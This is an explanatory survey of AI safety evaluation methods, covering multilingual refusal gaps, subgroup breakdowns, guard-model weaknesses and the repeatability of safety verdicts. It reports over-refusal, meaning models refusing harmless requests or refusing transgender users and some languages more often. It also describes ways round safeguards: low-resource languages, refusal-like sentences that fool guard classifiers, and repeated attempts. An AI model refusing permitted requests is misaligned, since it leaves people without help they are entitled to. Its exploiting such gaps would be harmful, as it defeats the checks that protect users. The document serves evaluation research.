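Finding a model to judge the answers was difficult because some refused. When the prompt was harmful, Gemini 3.8 Flash failed to return a verdict 5% of the time in English and 36% of the time in the African languages. An evaluator who discarded the missing verdicts would lose many more harmful items in the African languages than in English. GPT-5.6 Sol almost always returned a verdict, and human reviewers of Amharic, Swahili and Yoruba answers agreed with it at least 87% of the time.

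### Training data, translation and culture

The most common explanation for the gaps is training data. Models learn many languages from web text, but the later training that teaches them to refuse is mostly in English, as Mustafa and Wu point out. A model can therefore be fluent in a language without behaving safely in it.

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* provides evidence for this from three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. It grouped 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a huge archive of web pages, and measured how often the models refused harmful prompts:

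| Share of Common Crawl | Examples | Harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1% | English, French, Japanese | 87.9% |
| 0.1% to 1% | Arabic, Hindi, Korean | 78.9% |
| Below 0.1% | Swahili, Amharic, Yoruba | 43.9% |

Part of the drop in the last group may come from poor comprehension, because the judge in this study counted garbled answers as non-refusals. The amount of text also can't be the whole explanation, because Voxtral did much worse in Spanish and French than in English, although both are in the top group.

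Translation errors can also create or hide a gap. If a translator garbles a harmful request, the model may look safe because it gives a harmless answer, or it may not refuse because the request is no longer harmful. Such errors can be very common, and researchers have found them in a mathematics benchmark too. Mustafa and Wu describe a safety test, LinguaSafe, whose developers cut the error rate of their Bengali translations from 71% to 12% by having a language model and human reviewers revise them. Another team found that ChatGPT refused to translate some unsafe text and altered other passages. XSafety's developers had professionals proofread the translations twice, and in a later check of a tenth of the data, more than 99% passed.

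A request can also be harmful for reasons that only people in one country would notice. Choi and colleagues wrote 100 scenarios per country in which a user unknowingly plans something offensive or illegal, such as thanking someone in France with chrysanthemums, which signify death there. The ten leading models pointed out the problem 83.2% of the time when it was the main subject of a short prompt, but only 49.9% of the time when it was a detail in a longer task. On the longer tasks, the rate ranged from 69.5% for the United States to 37.7% for India.

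Translated prompts keep the request the same across languages but miss local harms. Prompts written for each country include those harms, but the results are harder to compare. AfriGuard partly avoids this problem by providing each local prompt in both English and an African language, although its Wolof and Zulu results still can't be compared on identical prompts.

### Recognising harm without refusing

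When a model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected it and answered anyway. The output looks the same in both cases, so *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* tried to tell them apart by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes a prompt.

The researchers recorded the activations h(x) for each prompt x at one layer of the model. They averaged them over harmful prompts and over harmless prompts in the ten languages with the most web text. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction v, and each prompt then gets a harmfulness score:

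v = (average for harmful − average for harmless) / length of the difference

s(x) = h(x) · v

The score is high when a prompt's activations resemble those of harmful prompts. When the researchers removed the direction from the activations, the refusal rate for harmful prompts in the ten languages fell to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in the other two.

They then computed the same score for prompts in low-resource languages, which have less text. If a model had no usable information about harm in those languages, a harmful prompt would outscore a harmless one only about half the time. In most of the languages, including some in which the model seldom refused, the harmful prompt scored higher more than 85% of the time. But harmful prompts in these languages had lower scores overall, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse. Artificially adding the direction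 back restored many of the refusals.

This suggests that developers could repair some failures with little extra data. The researchers trained a small classifier on the activations and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. They strengthened the direction when the classifier labeled a prompt harmful and removed it when the classifier labeled a prompt harmless. Across the six languages with the least text, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose from 9.8% to 12.7%.

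The remaining failures had different causes in different models. In Gemma, 94% of them occurred because the classifier missed the harm. In Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model still didn't refuse after the direction was strengthened. Qwen also distinguished poorly between harmful and harmless prompts in some languages to begin with. In Yoruba, it refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones. The study covers only small open models, and larger ones may work differently.

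### What reviews found about reporting

Research on AI safety in languages other than English is scarce. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) reviewed nearly 300 publications and found about a tenth as much work on Mandarin Chinese, the second most studied language, as on English. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska et al., 2026) examined 43 studies in more detail. Their datasets covered 111 languages, but very unevenly. About 90% of the datasets included at least one language from the best-resourced class, while fewer than 8% included one with almost no digital text. Many datasets relied on automatic translation, and just over half of the studies used language models as judges.

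Mustafa and Wu scored 37 benchmarks, including 27 safety benchmarks, from 0 to 2 on nine aspects of their design. The safety benchmarks scored highest on reporting results by language, averaging 1.44. Nineteen of the 27 received full marks for it, and the seven that scored zero each cover only one language. Most of the multilingual ones therefore publish the breakdown, but Mustafa and Wu say that they often fail to analyse the differences it reveals. They also criticise the field for using aggregate scores that hide differences between languages. Their scores are somewhat subjective, since a second rater gave exactly the same score only 51% of the time, but 92% of the ratings were within one point.

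The larger gaps are in what the benchmarks test. Only seven of the 27 focus on low-resource languages. Eighteen cover neither dialects nor the mixing of languages within a sentence, and only five systematically measure over-refusal. In *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B had an attack success rate near zero but refused harmless requests at a high rate in every language. Over-refusal can also differ between languages. LinguaSafe found that Claude was less likely to give unsafe answers in Arabic and Thai than in English but more likely to be oversensitive. A benchmark that measured only harmful answers would have missed the oversensitivity and made Claude look better in Arabic and Thai.

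Developers' own tests may cover few languages. The seven in which Anthropic tested harmful requests for Claude Fable 5.1 include none of AfriGuard's ten.

### Testing the model and the product separately

People usually use a model through a product that also has guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen prompts or answers for harmful content. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and serious cyberattacks in its brief *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). The brief recommends testing the model and the product separately. It says nobody yet knows whether the weaker results outside English come from the models, the classifiers or both, and developers need to know which part to fix.

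Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests in every language. A guard model misses 10% of those answers in English but 90% in Tamil. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the product's failure rates are

English: 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

Tamil: 0.10 × 0.90 = 9%

A developer who tested only the product would see that it is nine times worse in Tamil, but might then spend months retraining a model that has no particular problem with Tamil. Testing only the model would not reveal the gap.

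Real guard models' scores can differ this much between languages. Mustafa and Wu cite a test from Singapore on which WildGuard had an F1 of 78.9% in Singlish, Singapore's English-based creole, and 2.3% in Tamil. F1 combines the share of harmful items that a classifier catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. In AfriGuard, nearly half of the guard models had an F1 of 53.1% or less at telling harmful from harmless prompts in the African languages. Llama Guard and WildGuard tended to miss harmful prompts, while most of the others tended to flag harmless ones.

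Other filters can shut out whole groups of users. Some block text to which a language model assigns a low probability, on the assumption that attacks look unusual. In one study that Mustafa and Wu describe, such filters blocked 87.1% of harmless queries in Bengali. A product with these filters would rarely give harmful answers in Bengali, but it would also be nearly useless to Bengali speakers.

The Forum also wants evaluators to report results by language, type of harm and disagreement between raters instead of as a single score, and to check judge models separately in each language. It cites a joint test in which government institutes from several countries, led by Singapore's, translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Judge models and human experts disagreed most in Japanese and Telugu.

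Nobody can test all of the world's roughly 7,000 languages in depth, so the Forum suggests three tiers: full testing for priority languages, basic testing for others and a minimum standard for low-resource languages. It recommends that tests of deliberate attacks cover more languages, because an attacker can choose any language, including one that few of the product's ordinary users speak.

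## Safety scores broken down by kind of request and by group of people

Evaluators can also break a safety score down by what a request asks for, and by who sends it or appears in it. Researchers testing image-recognition programs did this years before chatbots became common, and two of their audits made concentrated failures widely known.

### Gender classification and skin type

In 2017, Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ offered programs that classify a face in a photograph as male or female. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested all three on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They built this dataset because existing ones contained few people with dark skin. In IJB-A, a US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were women with darker skin. A dermatologist assigned each politician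 one of six skin types, and they counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker". The table gives the error rates.

| Group | Share of dataset | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 21.3% | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 25.0% | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 23.3% | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 30.3% | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
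| Everyone | 100% | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

Darker-skinned women made up about a fifth of the dataset but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors. Looking at one property at a time would have been misleading. Face++ made its fewest errors on darker-skinned men, even though its overall error rate was 16.5% on darker skin and 4.7% on lighter skin.

An older dataset would have made the programs look better. With Microsoft's error rates for the four groups and IJB-A's mix of people, the overall error rate would have been

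0.044 × 20.8% + 0.160 × 6.0% + 0.202 × 1.7% + 0.594 × 0.0% ≈ 2.2%

or about a third of the 6.3% in the table.

The European photographs tended to be sharper than the African ones, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at the results for South African members of parliament alone. In that group, Microsoft's program misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women and nobody else. They caution that skin colour may still not be the cause, because it may be associated with face shapes or styles of dress and grooming that were rare in the training data.

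In response to the audit, the companies updated their programs and substantially reduced the gaps, especially for darker-skinned women, according to *Actionable Auditing*, a 2019 follow-up described in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026). Test data have improved less. *Skin Tone in the Wild* (2026) used an automatic classifier to sort the faces in several popular datasets on a ten-tone scale. None of the datasets, including those built for fairness tests, had a significant number of faces in the five darkest tones.

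### Collapsed lungs and chest drains

The second audit, reported in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), examined one of the collapsed-lung programs that rely on chest drains. No recorded label would have revealed this reliance. A radiologist looked through the program's errors and noticed that many of the cases it had missed showed no drain, then labelled every collapsed lung in the test set as having a drain or not.

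The audit measured performance with the AUC, the chance that the program scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. Because 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly measured performance on patients whom doctors had already treated.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call such unrecognised subsets hidden stratification. They found a milder example in a program that detects broken hips. It caught 98.1% of fractures overall but only 90.0% of those hard to see on the X-ray.

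Newer medical models can have much larger gaps. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision–Language Models* (Kale and Bajwa, 2026) tested five open vision-language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text. The models answered 6,048 yes-or-no questions about seven findings on chest X-rays, and the correct answer was "yes" for half of them. MedGemma had the highest accuracy, 69.8%, followed by Lingshu with 62.0%, so a hospital choosing by accuracy would have picked MedGemma. But MedGemma recognised only 38% of the 432 collapsed lungs, while Lingshu recognised 67%.

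Two other models, HuatuoGPT-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL, recognised none of the 432. They often described the lungs as healthy in fluent medical language, so their answers would have given a doctor no hint of the error. Their overall accuracy was 53.4% and 51.8%, barely better than guessing, which gave some warning but didn't show which findings they missed. HuatuoGPT-Vision, for example, caught 64% of infiltrations despite missing all 432 of these cases. Both models also scored zero on 432 cases from a second dataset, in which radiologists had outlined each collapsed lung. A version of Qwen2.5-VL ten times larger found only 19 of the original 432.

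### Twenty models and ten kinds of request

The same kind of breakdown for language models usually starts from a list of policy areas. *Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (Contreras, 2025) tested 20 commercial models in May and June 2025. Contreras wrote ten safety policies and used software from the company Aymara to generate 25 prompts for each. A judge model marked every answer safe or unsafe, and Contreras then removed 24 prompts that the judge had scored inconsistently, leaving 226. A human reviewer checked 5% of the answers and agreed with the judge on 93% of those.

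The average safety score over all models and domains was 73.2%.

| Domain | Average of 20 models | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 77.3% | 100% |
| Malicious use, such as scams | 91.8% | 68.0% | 100% |
| Hate speech and bias | 91.1% | 68.2% | 100% |
| Illegal activities | 84.6% | 52.0% | 100% |
| Self-harm | 79.5% | 50.0% | 100% |
| Copyright | 76.6% | 27.3% | 100% |
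| Child and animal abuse | 75.0% | 43.5% | 95.7% |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 8.7% | 100% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 20.0% | 90.0% |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 9.1% | 45.5% |

The best and worst domain averages differ by 71.4 points. The best and worst models' averages differ by less than half as much, 33.8 points. Claude Haiku 3.5 averaged 86.2% and Cohere's Command R averaged 52.4%. Yet Command R scored 90.9% on misinformation, twice Claude Haiku 3.5's score on privacy and impersonation (45.5%).

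Contreras's test statistics imply that the domain accounts for about 64% of the variance across all 200 scores (one for each model in each domain) and the model for about 15%. The remaining 21% comes from chance and from models having different strong and weak domains.

The choice of model still matters. Contreras found no significant difference between any two models after correcting for multiple comparisons, but that test treated the huge differences between domains as random noise. Because all the models answered the same prompts, an evaluator can subtract each domain's average first. The F statistic, which compares the variation between models with the leftover variation, then rises from 1.68 to about 6.4, far more than chance would explain. The choice matters most in particular domains, such as sexually explicit content, where the models ranged from 8.7% to 100%. A developer of an app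 for teenagers would learn much more from the results in that domain than from the overall ranking.

The domain averages are less reliable than they look. Each is based on 20 to 25 prompts, and testing 20 models on the same prompts doesn't enlarge the sample of requests. The prompts also differ in difficulty for reasons unrelated to the domain. For sexually explicit content, Contreras gave the generator extra instructions to produce harder prompts. Contreras also counted any impersonation of a public figure without consent as a violation, but notes that developers may see some of it as satire. The 24.3% therefore partly measures how far the developers' rules differ from Aymara's.

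### Guard models and refusal-like wording

A weak spot can also depend on how an answer is worded. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested nine guard models from six families on harmful answers. They inserted a short refusal into the answers but left the harmful content unchanged, so the correct verdict was still "harmful".

Their main measure is the detection failure rate, the share of all harmful answers that a guard flags in the original version but lets through with at least one of three such sentences added. As a control, they added three sentences that contain no refusal, such as a fact about geography. The table shows results on WildGuardTest, which has 282 harmful answers, with each added sentence placed at the start of the answer.

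| Guard model | F1, original answers | Harmful answers caught, original | Detection failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 75.9% | 67.4% | 37.7% |
| GuardReasoner 1B | 78.4% | 74.1% | 21.7% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 66.8% | 64.2% | 18.1% |
| GuardReasoner 8B | 79.3% | 75.5% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | 76.3% | 76.6% | 8.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.1% | 62.4% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 79.0% | 81.2% | 6.0% |
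| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | 74.0% | 71.3% | 5.6% |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | 73.4% | 64.9% | 4.9% |

WildGuard originally caught 67.4% of the harmful answers, but adding refusal-like sentences made it miss more than half of those. The control sentences had almost no effect (0.7%). The control rates for the two Nemotron guards were 5.3% and 3.6%, so refusal-like wording affected them only slightly more than the control sentences did.

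Failure rates can also be high when the sentence comes at the end. On a second test set, Aegis2 Test, the smaller Llama Guard 3 had a failure rate of 8.1% with the sentence at the start and 39.1% with it at the end. WildGuard's rate reached 59.4% with it at the end.

The ordinary F1 scores do not show this failure. WildGuard has a higher F1 than either Nemotron guard, although its failure rate is about seven times theirs. The training data is probably the reason. WildGuard's developers trained it on WildGuardMix, which contains 21,286 answers to harmful prompts. Half are refusals, and none of the refusals is labeled harmful. A guard that treats refusal wording as proof of harmlessness makes no mistakes on these refusals, so training does not discourage this shortcut. WildGuardTest comes from the same dataset. If it also contains almost no harmful answers with refusal-like wording, it does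 not test for this failure.

The two Nemotron guards learned from data with more varied safe answers, including some that explain a danger or redirect the conversation. They also differ from the other guards in other ways, so this comparison doesn't prove that the training data caused the shortcut. Developers can weaken the shortcut without retraining the guard. In seven of the guards, Feng and colleagues identified the internal components most involved in the shortcut and switched them off. These made up at most 8.6% of the components in any guard. The average failure rate on WildGuardTest fell from 16.4% to 3.4%, and the average F1 hardly changed.

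### Refusals that depend on who is asking

A model can also treat people unequally by refusing some of them more often. In *Refusal as Silence*, Luo, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that accepts images, to classify faces as female or male, and varied only what the user said about their own identity. The model refused significantly more often when the user identified as transgender or non-binary.

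An earlier version of the study, *A Sociotechnical Lens for Evaluating Computer Vision Models* (2024), gives the rates. It used 630 single-face images, 20 combinations of race and gender, and a prompt with no stated identity.

| User's stated race | Refused, transgender user | Refused, non-binary user |
|---|---|---|
| White | 56.0% | 30.5% |
| Asian | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| Black | 39.7% | 40.4% |
| Hispanic | 38.2% | 25.4% |
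| Native American or Alaska Native | 32.1% | 18.0% |

Refusal rates were much lower for users who said they were men or women. As in *Gender Shades*, the results depended on the combination of traits. Among transgender users, white users had the highest refusal rate, but among non-binary users they had only the third highest.

The pictures were the same in every condition, so if a model should never guess a stranger's gender from a photograph, it should refuse every user. It is less clear what the model reacted to, because the word "transgender" in a question with only two possible answers may have made the question seem sensitive, whoever was asking. The test also used only one wording for each identity, so the 630 images give little evidence of how the rates would change if users introduced themselves differently.

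Refusals can also depend on the person in the picture. *VISTA* (2026) compared six vision-language models across five demographic groups. Qwen2-VL refused 50.8% of the time for Asian people and 35.4% for Black people, and Phi-3.5-Vision refused 64.7% of the time for Asian people and 49.1% for Middle Eastern people. The other four models refused at most 2.2% of the time for any group. *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026) asked GPT and Gemini models to alter photographs of people, and sent each request five times. The models refused requests with the word "gay" more often than those with "straight", and requests that named Asian or Hispanic identities more often than those that named Black or White ones. Gemini refused less often than GPT, and its decisions were more consistent.

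### Bias tests that discard refusals

Many tests of social bias would miss these differences because they score only what a model writes when it answers. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) show how this happens in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, where they gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about, for example, renting a room to the person. The other asked what should be done about, for example, a request for housing assistance. Each set produced 360 answers.

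Of the 720 answers, 154 were refusals, all from Llama 3.1 8B. In the first set, this model refused 43 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 2.15. In the second set, it refused 58 of 60 about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans, a ratio of 1.76. A standard bias test deletes refusals before scoring, so its score doesn't reflect this difference.

Keeping the refusals doesn't solve the problem. Kashif and colleagues passed them to seven scoring tools: two word lists, a classifier for toxic language and four judge models. The tools that could distinguish between answers at all mostly treated a polite refusal as unbiased. Suppose a tool flags a share b of the answers that a model gives and none of its refusals. If the model refuses a share r of the prompts, the tool flags

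(1 − r) × b

of all the responses. With Llama's refusal rates from the first set and b = 40% for both nationalities, this gives

North Koreans: (1 − 0.717) × 40% = 11.3%

Americans: (1 − 0.333) × 40% = 26.7%

The people the model refuses more often now seem to face less than half as much bias. The effect in the actual data was smaller because two of the three models never refused. As judge, Llama 3.1 flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans, and including refusals lowered the ratio to 2.03. With Mistral as judge, the ratio fell from 4.96 to 3.78.

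One word list did show a rising ratio, but only because it contained a common auxiliary verb that also appears in refusals. The rise vanished once Kashif and colleagues deleted that verb. An early version of the refusal filter also missed 20 refusals, all in answers about North Koreans, because it searched for straight apostrophes and those refusals used curly ones. In the second set, that error alone would have reduced the ratio of refusal rates from 1.76 to 1.15.

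Kashif and colleagues argue that a better judge wouldn't help, because a judge evaluates one answer at a time and the inequality exists only between groups of answers. They recommend reporting each group's refusal rate next to the bias found in completed answers. Their evidence is narrow, since only one model refused. That model may have been reacting to international sanctions on North Korea rather than to nationality itself, but the argument about scoring holds either way.

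Safety tests usually keep refusals in the results and count them as safe, as Contreras did. This makes sense for harmful prompts, but it means a model can't lose points for refusing one group more than another, so evaluators also need harmless prompts and an over-refusal rate for each group.

### What predefined categories miss

A common objection to all these breakdowns is that the evaluator chooses the categories, so the results can reveal only the failures that somebody thought to look for. The arithmetic supports it. Suppose a model fails 80% of requests with some unusual phrasing and 2% of all others, and that 5% of the requests in every domain have this phrasing. The failure rate in every domain is then

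0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 2% = 5.9%

The breakdown by domain is perfectly flat, and an evaluator might conclude that the failures are spread evenly.

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues make the same point about medical labels. A list of subgroups can't reveal failures in an important subgroup it leaves out, and a new treatment or disease can make any list obsolete. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) adds that some causes of failure, such as subtle differences in how a machine takes an image, never appear in clinical records. Categories can also exclude people. *Gender Shades* had to use the labels "male" and "female" because the companies' programs did, so it couldn't measure how those programs treated transgender people.

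Still, a gap between labelled groups can lead researchers to a cause that nobody had labelled. Several studies had found that programs detect collapsed lungs better in one sex than in the other. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) confirmed the gap, but found no significant difference once the test data had the same balance of chest drains for men and women. The breakdown by sex had revealed a real problem, but the gap came mostly from the programs' reliance on drains. A developer who attributed it to sex itself might have collected more X-rays of the disadvantaged sex and left that reliance in place.

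Fixing the categories in advance also keeps the number of comparisons small, so fewer groups look bad by chance. For some groups, the breakdown is useful whatever causes the difference in scores. If a model refuses transgender users more often, they are worse off whether their identity or a single word triggers the refusals.

Adding more labels helps only until the groups become too small. Splitting Aymara's 226 prompts by ten domains, five languages and four groups of users would leave about one prompt for each of the 200 combinations. Evaluators can instead start from the failures and look for what they have in common, either by reading them or with a search algorithm. They then need to check the successes for the same property, as the radiologist did by labelling every collapsed lung in the test set. A large number of missed cases without drains could simply have meant that most patients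 had no drain, but the labels showed that four out of five had one.

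## Asking the same question many times

Breaking scores down by language, topic or user requires labelled prompts. Without labels, an evaluator can still learn more about a prompt by sending it to the model again. The answers often differ because a language model usually picks each word at random from the likely continuations. When the temperature setting is 0, the model always picks the most likely word, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely words more often.

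### Two meanings of a 3% failure rate

Suppose a model has a 3% failure rate on a safety test. It might fail every time on 3% of the prompts and never on the rest, or it might fail 3% of the time on every prompt. An evaluator who sends each prompt once would expect the same score in both cases.

After ten tries per prompt, the share of prompts with at least one failure is still 3% in the fixed case. In the random case it is

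1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

When the same prompts fail in every run, the developer can look for what they have in common. This doesn't work when failures are random, because the list of failing prompts changes with every run and any pattern in it is due to chance.

Several measures distinguish the two cases. Let pᵢ be the failure rate of item i, the share of runs that would fail if the evaluator repeated the item indefinitely, and let p̄ be the average of pᵢ over all items. An item flips when its safety verdict changes between runs, and the flip rate is the share of items that flip at least once.

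| Measure | Formula | Fixed case | Random case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-item failure rate | pᵢ | 100% for 3% of items, 0% for the rest | 3% for every item |
| At least one failure in ten runs | Average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)¹⁰ | 3% | 26.3% |
| All ten runs fail | Average of pᵢ¹⁰ | 3% | Almost 0% |
| Flip rate over ten runs | Average of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)¹⁰ − pᵢ¹⁰ | 0% | 26.3% |
| Entropy, in bits | Average of −pᵢ log₂ pᵢ − (1 − pᵢ) log₂ (1 − pᵢ) | 0 | 0.19 |
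| Run-to-run correlation | Variance of pᵢ / [p̄ (1 − p̄)] | 1 | 0 |

Entropy measures how unpredictable the verdict is. It is 0 for an item that always gives the same result and 1 for an item that fails half the time. The run-to-run correlation is the intraclass correlation with runs grouped by prompt, instead of prompts grouped by template.

Real models fall between the two cases. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, a 2025 paper, derives a formula for the chance that an outcome occurs at least once in repeated runs when per-item rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Under this formula, with an average failure rate of 3% and a run-to-run correlation of 0.5, 8.5% of prompts would fail at least once in ten runs and 14.5% in 100. In the random case, 95% of prompts would fail at least once in 100 runs.

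### How the number of runs changes the result

Flip rates from tests with different numbers of runs aren't comparable. A prompt that fails 3% of the time has a 26% chance of flipping in ten runs and a 46% chance in 20. Chouldechova and colleagues criticise comparisons between an attack that gets 392 attempts at each prompt and attacks that get one. If each attempt independently had a 3% chance of success, 392 attempts would raise the success rate from 3% to almost 100% without any improvement in the attack.

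Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sent about 90 prompts to four models, first three times each and then 100 times each, at temperature 0. For every model, fewer prompts stayed free of failures over 100 runs. That is what the arithmetic predicts for any model with occasional failures, so the drop says little by itself. The failure rates are more informative, but they depend heavily on what counts as a failure:

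| What counts as a failure | Gemma 3N E4B | GPT-OSS 20B | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 5.4% | 1.3% | 4.2 |
| Harmful answers and other non-refusals | 19.5% | 1.7% | 11.4 |
| The same, plus gibberish | 19.5% | 7.8% | 2.5 |

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) points out that a prompt with no observed failures may still fail later, because ten runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 26%.

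Repetition can also change which model looks best. In *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), AI agents attempted 507 business tasks 20 times each. Kimi-K3 completed 93.9% of the tasks at least once, more than any other model. But its average estimated chance of completing a task in all 20 attempts was 17.6%, compared with 47.5% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth by average success and second by success in all 20 attempts. *Bank-World* (2026), which uses a similar measure for banking tasks, cautions that such figures predict future attempts only if the attempts are independent and the settings stay the same.

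For the overall average, repetition helps much less. With R runs per prompt and a run-to-run correlation of ρ, the standard error shrinks to

√[ρ + (1 − ρ)/R]

of its single-run value. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations between 0.59 and 0.95 on a programming test. At 0.59, even unlimited repetition would cut the standard error by only 23%, and at 0.95 by less than 3%. An evaluator who wants a more precise average should therefore add new prompts, and one who wants to know which prompts fail should repeat the ones already in the test.

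### Flips in four small models

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2026) measured how often safety verdicts on the same prompt change when a model answers it repeatedly. Larsen used 876 harmful prompts without jailbreak text, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Each prompt went 20 times to each of four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using five random seeds (starting numbers for the random draws) at each of four temperatures. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each of the 70,080 answers as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

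Larsen summarises each prompt with the Safety Stability Index (SSI):

SSI = number of answers with the most common label / 20

The index is 1 if all 20 answers have the same label, and Larsen calls a prompt unstable if it is below 0.8.

| Model | Flip rate, all 20 runs | Flip rate, temperature 0 | Flip rate, temperature 1 | Average SSI | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 0.965 | 78.5% |
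| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 0.944 | 79.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 0.938 | 81.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 0.938 | 92.5% |

The rates at a single temperature come from five runs, so they would be lower than the 20-run rates even if temperature had no effect. The average flip rate rose from 7.8% to 19.4% between the two temperatures, which had the same number of runs.

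Many flips are mild. On average, 24.9% of prompts flipped under the three labels, but only 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. More than half of the flipping prompts therefore never switched into or out of full compliance.

A higher temperature makes the verdicts less repeatable, but it doesn't always make the answers less safe. Full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects this is because some answers became incoherent. In Broadwater's test, the failure rate of GPT-OSS 20B fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to about 3% at 0.8. Most of its failures at temperature 0 were gibberish.

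Larsen also asked how much an evaluator can trust a single run. The table compares the verdict from one or three runs with the majority verdict from all five runs at the same temperature, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model tested and Llama 3.1 70B as the judge.

| Runs | Temperature 0 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 98.7% | 95.1% | 92.8% | 90.3% |
| Three | 99.7% | 97.4% | 96.0% | 94.8% |

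These percentages are somewhat too high, because the runs being checked are among the five that decide the majority. The majority verdict is also the wrong standard when an attacker can try again. If a prompt gets a harmful answer 40% of the time, its majority verdict will usually be safe, but an attacker needs only 2.5 attempts on average to get one.

Across the four models, 454 of the 3,504 prompt-model pairs produced full compliance at least once. Of these 454 pairs, the median would take an attacker about two attempts, and 69% would take no more than five. The test could easily have missed rarer failures, since a prompt that produces full compliance 1% of the time has an 82% chance of never doing so in 20 runs.

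### The copyright cluster

To see which prompts were unstable, Larsen sorted them into 12 categories by searching for keywords. Requests for copyrighted text, such as a passage from a book, stood out:

| Category | Prompts | Average SSI | Unstable prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright | 112 | 0.568 | 89.3% |
| Misinformation | 30 | 0.822 | 20% |
| Hacking | 118 | 0.862 | 22% |
| Self-harm | 15 | 0.990 | 0% |

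Copyright prompts also had a full compliance rate of 45.9%. The rate over all prompts was 5.9% for Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3.1 70B as the judge. If both figures came from that run, copyright prompts would account for almost all of the full compliance, since 112 copyright prompts × 45.9% ≈ 51 and 876 total prompts × 5.9% ≈ 52.

But Larsen doesn't say which model and judge produced the category figures, and they don't match that run. At the rates in the table, copyright, misinformation and hacking together would have 132 unstable prompts, but the whole run had about 125. Unless the categories overlap, the figures must come from different data, so the cluster's share of all compliance is unknown.

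Copyright is an outlier in any case. Both judges labelled the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the overall compliance rate for these two models was 5.6% under one judge and 8.3% under the other. Larsen suggests the models are inconsistent because it is unclear whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful. By contrast, prompts with obviously dangerous words such as "bomb" were slightly more stable than average. However, the keyword method is crude and left 292 prompts, a third of the total, without a specific category.

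### Stable failures

The SSI measures how well the runs agree, not whether the answers are safe. A prompt that gets a harmful answer 20 times out of 20 has an SSI of 1, the same as a prompt the model always refuses. In the example at the start, the average SSI is 1 in the fixed case and about 0.97 in the random case, even though only the fixed case contains prompts that work for an attacker every time.

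Larsen's results show that the most stable model isn't necessarily the safest. Gemma 3 12B was the most stable of the four models but refused least often. It complied fully about 7% of the time, compared with about 1% for Qwen 3 8B, which tied for the lowest stability.

Within each model, prompts that drew more compliance tended to get less stable responses, and Larsen concludes that models respond inconsistently to borderline requests. Part of this correlation follows from how the SSI is defined. When a model refuses most prompts every time, any prompt it sometimes complies with must have a lower SSI, until compliance becomes the most common label.

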